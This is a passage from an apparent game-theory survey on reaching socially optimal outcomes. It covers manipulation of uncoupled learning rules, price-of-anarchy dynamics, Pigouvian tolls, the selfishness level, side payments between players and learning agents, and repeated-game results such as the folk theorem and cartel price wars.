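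If one player stubbornly cooperates in every round, the other learns to defect, because a payoff of 0.8 is easier to accept than 0.5 and nothing the second player does can make the first discontent. The total falls from 1.0 to 0.8, even though the stubborn player does what the optimum requires. In a three-player example, a stubborn player who plays their part in the optimum lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.2. With the stubborn player's action fixed, the payoff of one of the others no longer depends on anyone else's choices. That player deviates to gain 0.1, which lowers the other two players' combined payoff by 0.9. If a player instead chooses at random in every round, the others never settle, and all outcomes occur equally often in the long run.

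A player can also gain by deliberately departing from the rule. In Shah and Marden's version, a player accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)), and b acts as that player's weight in the total. If one player uses b = 1 and the other uses b = 1/2, the first player's payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation then has a weighted total of 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the outcome where only the first player defects has a weighted total of 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The players settle on the latter, so the first player gets 0.8 instead of 0.5.

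If the others already use the largest permitted b, the deviant can exploit them in another way. The deviant never experiments, but abandons a settled outcome occasionally, and much more often when their own payoff is low. Each departure unsettles the others and restarts the search, until the players reach an outcome that gives the deviant the highest payoff in the game.

A better design cannot solve this. Shah and Marden prove that for any completely uncoupled rule that always leads to the optimum, there is a game in which some player gains by abandoning it. The player only has to follow the same rule with false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could treat 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The falsified totals are 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 for that player's lone defection. Because the rule uses only payoffs, it leads to the lone defection, just as it would if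 the false payoffs were real.

*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) had already proved a similar result for rules that lead to Nash equilibrium instead of the optimum. In a certain class of two-player games, if each player's rule ignores the other's payoffs and the rules always lead to an equilibrium, at least one player would do better with a different rule, so the players' choice of rules is not itself an equilibrium.

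### Faster rules and communication

To speed up Pradelski and Young's rule, Taupin and colleagues have players stop experimenting once they get the highest possible payoff. If some outcome gives everyone that payoff, the players reach such an outcome and stay there. When payoffs vary at random, each player repeats an action for several rounds, averages the results and rounds the average. Taupin and colleagues also show that gradually lowering ε during play makes the convergence stronger.

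Communication does more to help players reach the best total. In *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (Nguyen, White and Nguyen, 2023), players tell each other how every possible action would affect their payoffs, and each player then learns from the total payoff instead of their own. The game then has common payoffs, so the optimum is always an equilibrium, though it may not be one under the players' original payoffs.

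Kiremitci and Sayin use one-bit messages, each a single 0 or 1. They point out that the older rules learn slowly because their guarantees require very little experimentation. Their method builds on two earlier papers and tests outcomes in phases.

1. Each player draws an action at random and mostly sticks to it throughout the phase, with a few trials of the alternatives to see whether any would pay more.
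2. A player who could gain more than a set tolerance signals 0.
3. Any other player signals 1 with a probability that rises with their payoff, and 0 otherwise.
4. After the last phase, each player permanently adopts the action that most often coincided with a 1 from everybody.

In the stag hunt, suppose a player with no reason to switch always signals 1 at a payoff of 4 and does so half the time at a payoff of 3. If both players draw stag, both always signal 1. If both draw hare, both signal 1 a quarter of the time. If they draw different actions, the stag hunter signals 0 because switching would gain 3. After 40 phases, the players will have signalled 1 together about ten times on stag and two or three times on hare, so both adopt stag. Interdependence is unnecessary because the signals give a hare hunter information that the payoffs alone do not.

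Excluding losses from the trial moves, the loss compared with always playing the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The tolerance can also be set high enough to include the optimum. But the players have to draw the right combination of actions by chance. With ten players and two actions each, the best of the 1,024 combinations comes up about once in 1,024 phases.

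The two earlier papers assumed that every player hears every other player's signals. Kiremitci and Sayin allow links that form and break, such as those between moving robots. Each player passes on a table of everyone's signals they have heard, labelled by phase. The players then compare the versions they received at different times and take a majority vote. If n players stay connected, a table covering n − 1 phases is enough for every signal to reach everyone.

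Shah and Marden suggest that communication might also protect against players who break the rules, since players who see only their own payoffs cannot detect a rule-breaker. One-bit signals alone do not provide this protection, because a player could send false ones.

### Whether players reach the worst equilibria

The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium, which matters only if players might reach it. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that learning players would leave the equilibria behind some of the best-known bounds.

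One example is the network with four drivers and three towns, where the total travel time is 10 minutes in the worst equilibrium and 4 in the best. In the worst equilibrium, every driver takes a detour, though the direct road would take just as long. The driver from P to Q could therefore take the direct road one day without lengthening their own trip.

| Driver who switches to the direct road | Minutes saved by switching | Total afterwards |
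|---|---|---|
| P to Q | 0 | 11 |
| R to Q | 2 | 7 |
| P to R | 1 | 6 |
| Q to R | 1 | 4 |

One harmless change gives the others a reason to switch, and the drivers end up in the best equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this bad equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential function, which means the potential falls in some directions away from it. Under a broad class of learning rules, a random starting point has zero probability of leading to it. In a three-driver example with the same price of anarchy, the worst equilibrium is a maximum of the potential, so drivers who keep improving their own travel times move away from it.

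These equilibria are fragile because every player in them is indifferent, as Hill and colleagues' theorem requires. Small changes to the travel times can make the bad equilibrium strictly stable, but Piliouras and colleagues argue that players would then reach it from only a negligible share of starting points.

Most mixed equilibria of games with a potential function are unstable for a similar reason. In the worst equilibrium of the game with strategies A, B and C, both players choose B with probability 1/4 and C otherwise. If one player chooses B slightly more often, B becomes the better reply, and both players move towards B.

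The argument does not apply to every bad equilibrium. A player who switches away from (C, C) alone in that game loses 1, and a hunter who gives up hare alone loses 3. Players who start near these equilibria will stay there, as the students in the large groups did at the lowest effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and players who learn from their own payoffs will usually move towards it.

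Learning can also produce results worse than any equilibrium. Suppose very many drivers choose between two identical roads that take x⁴ hours when a share x of them uses the road. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum, and each trip takes 1/16 of an hour. But if all drivers start on one road and move every day to the road that was faster the day before, they will all switch together, and every trip will take an hour. The total is then 16 times the optimum, while the worst case for equilibria with latencies of degree 4 is 2.15 times. With latencies of degree p, the same cycle gives a total 2ᵖ times the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning rules can produce this kind of cycle, or chaotic behaviour, if drivers react strongly to delays. Guarantees that play will approach an equilibrium require drivers to adjust in small enough steps.

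## Taxes and payments that make the optimum stable

When a player gains by deviating from the optimum, the others together lose at least as much. A tax equal to their loss, which economists call a *Pigouvian tax* after Arthur Pigou, would therefore remove the incentive to deviate. Players can also pay each other not to deviate, which requires no taxing authority.

### Charging players for the harm they do

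Choose a reference action rᵢ for each player, such as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Player i's tax is the amount by which the others would together be better off if player i took the reference action and they kept their own actions. After the tax, player i gets

uᵢ(s) − [Σⱼ uⱼ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ uⱼ(s)] = W(s) − Σⱼ uⱼ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where j runs over the other players. The last term does not depend on what player i does. Any unilateral deviation therefore changes the deviator's payoff by exactly the change in W. This makes W a potential function, so the optimum is an equilibrium.

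In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector lowers the other player's payoff by 0.6 if the other cooperates and by 0.8 if the other defects. Taxing the defector by these amounts gives the following payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
| **Defect** | 0.4, 0 | −0.6, −0.6 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Nobody defects, so nobody pays the tax.

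A tax of this kind does not always remove the bad equilibria. In the game with strategies A, B and C, it makes (A, A) stable, but (C, C) remains an equilibrium, because a player who switches from C while the other keeps playing it lowers W from 2 to 0 and so ends up worse off.

### Marginal-cost tolls

On a road with traffic x and latency ℓ(x), an additional driver spends ℓ(x) hours and delays the other drivers by a total of xℓ′(x) hours, where ℓ′(x) is the rate at which latency rises with traffic. A *marginal-cost toll* charges each driver the monetary value of that delay.

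With the toll, a driver's cost on the road is ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), which is the rate at which the total travel time xℓ(x) rises with traffic. The potential function that the equilibrium minimises therefore equals the total travel time, so the equilibrium is the optimum. The argument requires the cost with the toll to rise with traffic, as it does for polynomial latencies with no negative coefficients.

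In Pigou's network, the variable road has ℓ(x) = x, so the toll is equivalent to x hours, and a driver's travel time plus toll there is 2x hours. This equals the 1 hour on the fixed road when x = 1/2, which is the optimal split. If an hour is worth $20 to every driver, the toll is $10. Drivers on the variable road save half an hour and pay $10, so nobody gains by switching.

The toll reduces the average trip from 60 minutes to 45, but it doesn't make any driver better off by itself, because each driver's time and toll together are still equivalent to an hour. Half the drivers pay $10, so the revenue is $5 per driver. If the authority returns it in equal shares to everyone, whatever road they took, each driver gains the equivalent of 15 minutes.

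If the variable road takes x¹⁰⁰ hours, a trip on it takes about 36 seconds at the optimum, but the toll must be worth more than 59 minutes to keep the other 5% of drivers on the fixed road.

The authority needs to know how each road's travel time responds to traffic and how much drivers value their time, but not where they are going. The derivation assumes that everyone values time equally.

### The selfishness level

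Players might also stay at the optimum if each received a large enough share of the total payoff W. Apt and Schäfer define the *selfishness level* of a game as the smallest α for which adding αW to every player's payoff makes some optimum a pure equilibrium.

Suppose a player gains g by deviating from the optimum and lowers W by L. With the added share, the deviator also loses αL, so the deviation is no longer profitable if α is at least g/L, the appeal factor. The selfishness level is therefore the largest appeal factor of any profitable deviation from the optimum. If there are several optima, it is the smallest of their values.

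In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfishness level is 0.4/0.2 = 2. With α = 2, a player facing a cooperator gets 0.6 + 2 × 1.2 = 3 by cooperating and 1 + 2 × 1.0 = 3 by defecting. In the public goods game with four players, the selfishness level is 12/12 = 1. With α = 1, if the other three players contribute, a player gets 32 + 128 = 160 by contributing and 44 + 116 = 160 by keeping the money.

Paying these shares on top of the original payoffs is expensive. In the prisoner's dilemma, an outsider would have to pay 4.8 when both players cooperate, four times what they earn themselves. Apt and Schäfer note that a designer can achieve the same effect by redistributing what the players already earn. With n players, this is equivalent to pooling a share αn/(1 + αn) of everyone's payoff and splitting the pool equally.

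| Game | Selfishness level | Share of payoffs to pool |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 80% |
| Public goods, 4 players, return 0.4 | 1 | 80% |
| Public goods, 10 players, return 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Public goods, 100 players, return 0.4 | 0.015 | 61% |
| Public goods, 100 players, factor fixed at 1.6 | 1.64 | 99.4% |

A selfishness level near zero can therefore still require a large intervention. With a hundred players and a return of 0.4, each player needs only 1.5% of W, but W is the sum of all the players' payoffs and every player needs that share, so the payments total about 150% of W.

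Unlike the price of stability, the selfishness level doesn't change when we add the same number to every payoff, because this affects neither the deviator's gain nor the fall in W.

For some games the selfishness level is infinite. In the pasture game, where players take fractions of a shared resource, a very small deviation from the optimum raises the player's own payoff by many times more than it lowers W, so no finite share of W is enough. A fee can still make the optimum stable. With two players, each takes 1/4 at the optimum, and taking a little more lowers the other player's payoff by 1/4 per unit. If each player pays a fee of 1/4 per unit taken, taking 1/4 is the best reply when the other player also takes 1/4.

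A share of W also does not help if the players prefer different optima. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Either player may also stand their coin on its edge, which gives both −1. The only pure equilibrium is for both to do so, for a total of −2. Every outcome without a coin on its edge totals 0 and is optimal, but the loser always gains by switching to another optimum, and a share of W does not discourage this because the total stays the same.

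### Players who pay each other

When both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 0.4 and the other loses 0.6. Each player would therefore pay up to 0.6 for the other to cooperate, and 0.4 is enough. For example, each could make a binding promise to pay 0.5 if the other cooperates.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 |

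Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out. This is an example of Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people who harm each other will agree on an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

The promises in the table make the optimum stable, but selfish players may prefer to make other promises. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked which promises players would choose. In their model, all players know each other's payoffs. They simultaneously make public offers of payments that can depend on all players' actions, and then play the game. A court enforces the offers.

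Suppose player 2 has promised 0.5 for cooperation, and player 1 makes these two promises instead of the matching one:

- to pay player 2 0.21 if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates;
- to pay player 2 2 if player 1 cooperates.

Player 1's promise to pay 2 if they cooperate makes cooperation so expensive that player 1 is certain to defect. Player 2 then gets 0.21 by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting, so player 2 cooperates. Player 1 gets 0.79 instead of 0.6 and never pays the 2. The total payoff is 1.0 instead of 1.2.

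Player 2 cannot prevent this with a different offer, because player 1 can promise to hand back whatever player 2 has promised to pay and add the two promises above. Either player can therefore secure almost 0.8 by making the right offer. Mutual cooperation could result from strategic offers only if it gave each player at least that much, but it totals only 1.2.

Offers can even upset an optimum that is already an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues use a version of chicken to illustrate this.

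| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total is highest, at 3, when the row driver swerves and the column driver goes straight, and neither gains by switching. But suppose the row driver promises to pay the column driver 20 in that outcome. The row driver would then get −19 there, which is worse than crashing, so going straight is better for the row driver whatever the column driver does. The column driver then does best to swerve. The row driver gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, but the total falls to 2.

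Jackson and Wilkie find that offers lead to efficient outcomes in some games, including some versions of the pasture game and of price competition between firms. Offers fail to do so in others, including Cournot competition and voluntary contributions to a public good. Earlier studies found that people can reach efficient contributions by promising to match each other's donations, as large donors to public radio do. Those studies allowed only limited kinds of promises, and Jackson and Wilkie show that players who can make other kinds have a reason to do so.

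With three or more players, their results are closer to Coase's prediction. One difference is that players can commit themselves more firmly. If player 2 promises to pay player 1 a penalty for giving in, player 1 can return the penalty as part of a bribe. If player 2 promises the penalty to player 3 instead, player 1 has to cover it with their own money to bribe player 2.

Where offers of payment fail to make the optimum stable, Jackson and Wilkie expect other institutions to develop, such as limits on the offers people may make, third parties who hold money as security, and binding adjudication.

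### Small promises in several rounds

Geffner and colleagues (2025) designed such restrictions. Players make promises over several rounds, and each round has a small limit on how much a player can promise for any outcome. After each round, everyone votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with the promises made so far. Players may also promise to destroy money instead of paying it to someone.

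For example, suppose two players each choose A or B, and the maximum is 1 per round.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose A, although their payoffs would total 7 if both chose B. If the row player could make a single unlimited offer, the offer would be just enough to stop the column player from switching away from B. The column player would then get about −2, which is less than in the original equilibrium.

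When promises are made in rounds, the row player promises to pay 1 more for (B, B) in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs there to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop and both choose A. The promises in a single round are too small to make A a bad reply to A, so this threat remains credible, and the player who departed gets 0 instead of 4 or 3.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in every finite game, apart from certain degenerate cases. Players can reach any division of the optimal total that gives everyone more than they get in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Such agreements are stable, but players still have to agree on one of the many possible divisions. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gains.

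### Payments between learning agents

Advertisers often bid in online auctions through software that learns from experience. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, studied what happens if such programs can also pay each other. Each player sets a rule for the payments their program makes. The programs then play many rounds, and their average regret approaches zero.

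One player can sometimes lead everyone to the best equilibrium almost for free. Suppose two programs play the stag hunt and both have learned to hunt hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a program that hunts hare gets 3, and a program that hunts stag alone gets 0. The owner of one program promises to pay the other owner 4 whenever the other program hunts stag and the first hunts hare. Stag now gives the other program's owner 4 in either case, so that program learns to hunt stag. The first program's best choice is then stag too. Both owners get 4 instead of 3, and the first owner pays almost nothing after the learning phase.

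Kolumbus and colleagues prove that whenever the optimum is an equilibrium but the programs don't reach it, some player gains by offering payments of this kind. If the optimum is not an equilibrium, the player also has to compensate the others for what they would gain by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who paid the other 0.4 for mutual cooperation would be left with 0.2, the same as under mutual defection. A player who instead defects and pays the other slightly more than 0.2 to cooperate keeps almost 0.8. Both players are then better off than under mutual defection, but the total is only 1.0. Kolumbus and colleagues show that in symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, equilibria with such payments reach at least half of the optimal total.

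With two players, neither is worse off in an equilibrium in payment rules than they would be without payments. A player who was worse off could restore the original game by returning all the money received and making no other payments. With more players, a payment between two of them may harm a third who cannot cancel it.

Auctions illustrate this, with the seller as the third party. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two bidders value an item at $10 and $8 and bid those amounts, the winner pays $8. If bidders can pay each other, the first bidder's program can pay the other a few cents to bid zero and then win the item for nothing. The bidders' total payoff rises from $2 to $10, but the seller loses $8, so the total for all three stays the same. In a two-bidder first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, payments between bidders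 can reduce the seller's revenue by more than half. The bidder with the lower value also sometimes wins, which wastes up to 9% of the possible total.

### Self-enforcing transfers

The promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model can depend on what every player does, including the player who makes them. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, consider simpler ones. Each player promises each other player a fixed sum, which the recipient gets only by following a prescribed strategy. The strategies and promises form a *self-enforcing transfer equilibrium* if they meet two conditions:

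- **Stability.** No player could gain more by deviating than the payments they would lose.
- **Compatibility.** No player promises any group of others more than the player would lose if that whole group deviated in the most harmful way.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation meets both conditions if each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating. A player who defected would gain 0.4 but lose the 0.4 payment, and each player promises less than the 0.6 they would lose if the other defected.

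Liu and colleagues prove that suitable promises can support any optimum in a game whose payoffs come from pairs of players, which includes every two-player game. In the proof, each player promises every other player the full amount that the promiser could lose if that other player deviated. A player who deviates from the optimum therefore forfeits promises worth at least what the others lose, which is at least what the deviator gains.

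The restriction to pairs matters for compatibility. Suppose a project is worth 5 to player 1 and fails if either of two partners leaves. Player 1 would pay up to 5 to keep one partner from leaving, but not 5 to each, because player 1 loses 5 whether one partner leaves or both do.

Even in games of pairs, the optimum is NP-hard to find. But promises can also support any outcome at which no small change in the players' strategies would raise W, and a fast algorithm can find an approximate one. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with 64 players, learners who paid each other reached higher totals and had less to gain by deviating than learners who did not.

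### Withdrawing a promise and then deviating

Compatibility assumes that a player who withdraws a promise still follows the prescribed strategy, but the player might also deviate. Liu and colleagues give an example in which doing both always destabilises the optimum.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The total is highest when both cooperate. The row player would gain 0.4 by defecting, so the column player must promise at least 0.4. The row player will promise at most 0.2 in return, because a row player who withdrew the promise and kept cooperating would still receive the column player's payment and would get at least 0.4 from the game instead of 0.6. This leaves the column player with at most 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. The column player does better by withdrawing the promise and defecting, which gives at least 0.5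 whatever the row player does.

No promises can make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of this two-stage game. A promise of 0.4 from the column player does make it a self-enforcing transfer equilibrium, because that definition treats each player as two people with the same interests, one who chooses the promise and one who chooses the action, and none of these people gains by changing their decision alone.

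### Binding offers from a mediator

Liu and colleagues rule out this double deviation with a mediator who offers each player a contract prescribing a strategy and a payment. Payments may be negative, and they add up to zero across players. A player can accept the whole contract or decline it, but cannot accept the payment and then deviate.

Each player accepts the contract if it gives them at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves when everyone else tries to minimise it. Every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least this amount, so any outcome whose total is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium has enough to satisfy everyone. The mediator can give each player their guaranteed amount and split the rest equally. This works for the optimum of any finite game.

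In the example above, each player can secure 0.5, and 0.2 is left over at the optimum. Splitting this equally gives each player 0.6, the same as they get from mutual cooperation. The mediator doesn't need to move any money, because the binding contract alone makes cooperation stable.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that if a player declines, the others will respond in the way that hurts that player most, even if it also hurts them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this threat is not credible, but argue that a player who doesn't know the others' payoffs cannot predict what they would do instead.

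### Knowledge, enforcement and the budget

The schemes differ in how much someone has to know, who enforces them, and whether the payments add up to zero.

| Scheme | Who must know what | Who enforces it | Does the budget balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost toll | The authority: latencies, traffic and the value of time | The authority | Only if it returns the revenue |
| Added share of W | The designer: everyone's payoffs | The designer | No, but it does if players pool their payoffs |
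| Single round of offers | Players: everyone's payoffs | A court | Yes |
| Small promises in rounds | Players: everyone's payoffs | A court, plus limits and votes | Yes, unless players destroy money |
| Payments between learning agents | Owners: everyone's payoffs; programs: only their own results | The programs, under fixed rules | Yes |
| Self-enforcing transfers | Players: their own payoffs | Someone who checks what players did before releasing the money | Yes |
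| Mediator's contracts | The mediator: everyone's payoffs and what each could secure | The mediator, with legal force | Yes |

Self-enforcing transfers require the least from players, because each player's promises depend only on that player's own possible losses. Someone still has to hold the money until the game is over, or a player could promise to pay and then refuse. Compliance is easy to check if the prescribed strategies are pure, and there is always a pure optimum. If the strategies are mixed, a single action is not enough to tell whether a player used the right probabilities.

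## Repeated play

Players who expect to meet again can punish each other later for deviating now. This can make the optimum stable without payments, contracts or a mediator, if the players care enough about the future.

### Discounting and the grim trigger

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma in rounds, and after each round they play another with probability δ. A payoff t rounds ahead is then worth δᵗ times the same payoff now. Economists call δ the *discount factor*. It can also represent impatience, since people often value a payoff less the longer they wait for it. To compare a stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂, … with the payoff from a single round, we use the stream's discounted average, (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …). A player who gets 0.6 in every round has an average of 0.6.

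A player who follows the *grim trigger* strategy cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. If both follow it, each gets 0.6 in every round. A player who defects gets 1 once and 0.2 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

0.6 ≥ (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.2, which means δ ≥ (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

With δ = 0.75, the players expect four rounds. Cooperating throughout gives each of them 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and defecting from the start gives 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. With δ = 0.4, cooperating gives 1.0 and defecting gives 1.13, so cooperation breaks down.

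The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. Once both players have begun to defect, neither gains by stopping. This equilibrium is *subgame-perfect*, meaning that no player would gain by abandoning the plan after any sequence of earlier moves, including moves that the plan did not allow. The punishment need not last forever. With δ = 0.75, two rounds of mutual defection reduce a defector's discounted payoff by 0.4 × (0.75 + 0.5625) = 0.525, more than the 0.4 gained by defecting.

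Less patient players can take turns defecting instead. A player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 1 in the next round, and continues to alternate, for a discounted average of δ/(1 + δ). This is at least the 0.2 from permanent defection if δ is at least 0.25. Players with δ between 0.25 and 0.5 can therefore sustain a total of 1.0 per round by taking turns, although they cannot sustain the optimum of 1.2 in every round.

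Cooperation in repeated play depends on uncertainty about when the game ends. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, because no punishment can follow. They will then defect in the round before as well, because doing so cannot change what happens in the last round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

A known final round undermines cooperation less if the single-round game has several equilibria. Suppose two players play the game with strategies A, B and C exactly twice. They plan to choose A in the first round and B in the second, or C in the second if either player deviated in the first. A player who switches to B in the first round gets 6 + 1 = 7 over both rounds, compared with 5 + 3 = 8 for following the plan. The threat of the bad equilibrium therefore makes the optimum stable in the first round. However, the threat is weakened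 because both players would prefer to ignore it and choose B after a deviation.

### The folk theorem

The threat to return to a bad equilibrium works in other games too. Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the single round. This includes mutual cooperation in the game where promises of payment could not make it a Nash equilibrium. The row player in that game gets 0.6 from mutual cooperation, 1 from defecting alone and 0.5 from mutual defection, so a discount factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 is enough.

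The punishment can be harsher than a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. No equilibrium, repeated or not, can give a player less on average. According to the *folk theorem*, patient players can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than their minimax value. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it.

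Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of the folk theorem with discounting and credible punishments. With two players, if average payoffs can be reached by mixing outcomes and give each player more than their minimax value, some subgame-perfect equilibrium has exactly those averages when the discount factor is close enough to 1. The players can mix outcomes with a public random device, or approximately by alternating between them.

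The difficulty in the proof is that punishing a deviator may hurt the punisher more than the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin have each player use the strategy that minimises the other's best possible payoff for a fixed number of rounds, after which both return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. Both players accept a few bad rounds because refusing only postpones the return to good ones. Threatening ever longer punishments for those who fail to punish would not solve the problem, because discounting means that distant punishments have almost no effect on players' choices.

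With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. The players can then reward those who carried out a punishment without also rewarding the deviator. The condition fails if three players each choose heads or tails, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so every minimax value is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average, since any reward for the punishers would also go to the player they punished.

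Fudenberg and Maskin also show that players can cooperate even when they know which round is the last, if they are slightly unsure about each other. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will follow grim trigger no matter what. Defecting with v rounds left gives at most 1 + 0.2(v − 1). Following grim trigger gives at least 0.05 × 0.6v + 0.95 × 0.2(v − 1), which is higher when v is at least 50. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players can therefore cooperate for at least the first 950.

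### An optimum that no patience can sustain

Repetition cannot sustain an optimum that leaves some player below their minimax value. Tripling the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma creates such an optimum.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1.8, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 0.6, 0.2 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when only the row player defects. The column player then gets 0, but can secure 0.2 by defecting in every round, so no equilibrium of the repeated game has this outcome in every round.

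The players can get closer to 3 by alternating between this outcome and mutual cooperation, which compensates the column player.

| Share of rounds in which both cooperate | Row player's average | Column player's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 2/5 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 2.76 |
| 1/3 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The limit on the average total is 2.8, where the column player's average falls to 0.2. Mixing in the other two outcomes would only lower the total. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any total below 2.8, but totals closer to 2.8 require more patience. Alternating every other round gives a total of 2.7 and requires a discount factor of about 0.85. The column player is the one who must be patient, because their average is only slightly above what they would get by defecting. In a single round, the optimal total of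 3 is 3.75 times the equilibrium total of 0.8. With patient players, the ratio falls to about 3/2.8 = 1.07. To close the remaining gap, the row player would have to pay the column player.

### Bad equilibria in repeated games

The folk theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor, and in other games repetition adds equilibria that are worse than any equilibrium of the single-round game.

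In the first version of chicken, drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Repetition makes the optimum of 12 easy to sustain. If one driver goes straight when both should swerve, the drivers can switch permanently to the equilibrium in which that driver always swerves and gets 2. This threat deters going straight if the discount factor is at least (7 − 6)/(7 − 2) = 0.2.

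But 2 is also each driver's minimax value. If the drivers crash in slightly less than two thirds of the rounds and both swerve in the rest, each averages slightly more than 2. Sufficiently patient drivers can sustain this too, because refusing to crash triggers a punishment with even more crashes. The worst equilibrium total falls from 9 in the single round to just above 4 in the repeated game. Repetition lowers the price of stability to 1 but raises the price of anarchy from 1.33 to nearly 3, so it matters more which equilibrium the players reach.

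### Punishing players who did nothing wrong

Grim trigger lowers payoffs when players cannot see exactly what the others did. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma observe only an alarm, which always sounds when someone defects but also sounds by mistake in 1% of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent punishment after the first alarm lowers each player's average from 0.6 to about 0.40, even if nobody defects before the alarm. If they cooperate again after two rounds of punishment, the average is about 0.59 and players still do not gain by defecting.

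*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) applies this idea to cartels. Several firms agree to restrict their output, but each sees only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. When the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all firms return to the output of Cournot competition for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

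In Green and Porter's equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price was due to weak demand. They still go through with the price war, because producing the Cournot output is each firm's best reply when the others do the same. If they ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished. Economists had often read recurring price wars as evidence that attempts to form a cartel were failing. Green and Porter show that they can also be part of a cartel that works.

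The cartel may be unable to sustain the output that maximises joint profit. Under the best agreement of this type, firms produce more than a monopoly would, even in normal times. This gives up some profit but makes cheating less tempting, so price wars can be rarer or shorter.

A cartel with patient firms might still lose very little, but *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a game in which the loss does not shrink however patient the players are. Two partners each choose an effort a, which costs them qa². Their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to 1, and success gives each partner a payoff of 1. They see whether the project succeeded but not each other's effort. The table shows the case q = 2.8.

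| | Effort of each partner | Probability of success | Payoff of each partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single round | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Optimum | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.71 |

At the optimum, a little more effort takes twice as much from a partner's payoff as the higher chance of success adds to it. To keep both partners at this effort, each failure must therefore reduce each partner's future payoffs by a further 1. But the project fails in 29% of rounds even when both do their part, so punishments would take about 0.29 per round from each partner's payoff of 0.36, leaving only 0.07. Rewards after a success cannot make up for this loss, because no future play can give the partners more than the best equilibrium does. Greater patience does not help, because the punishment must be the same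 size whatever the discount factor.

In the best equilibrium, the partners work so hard that failure is impossible unless someone shirks. They never have to carry out a punishment, but each round they put in more effort than it is worth.

In a single round of a partnership, generally no rule for dividing the output among the partners leads to efficient effort, because part of what each partner contributes goes to the others (Holmström 1982, cited in Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi 2021).

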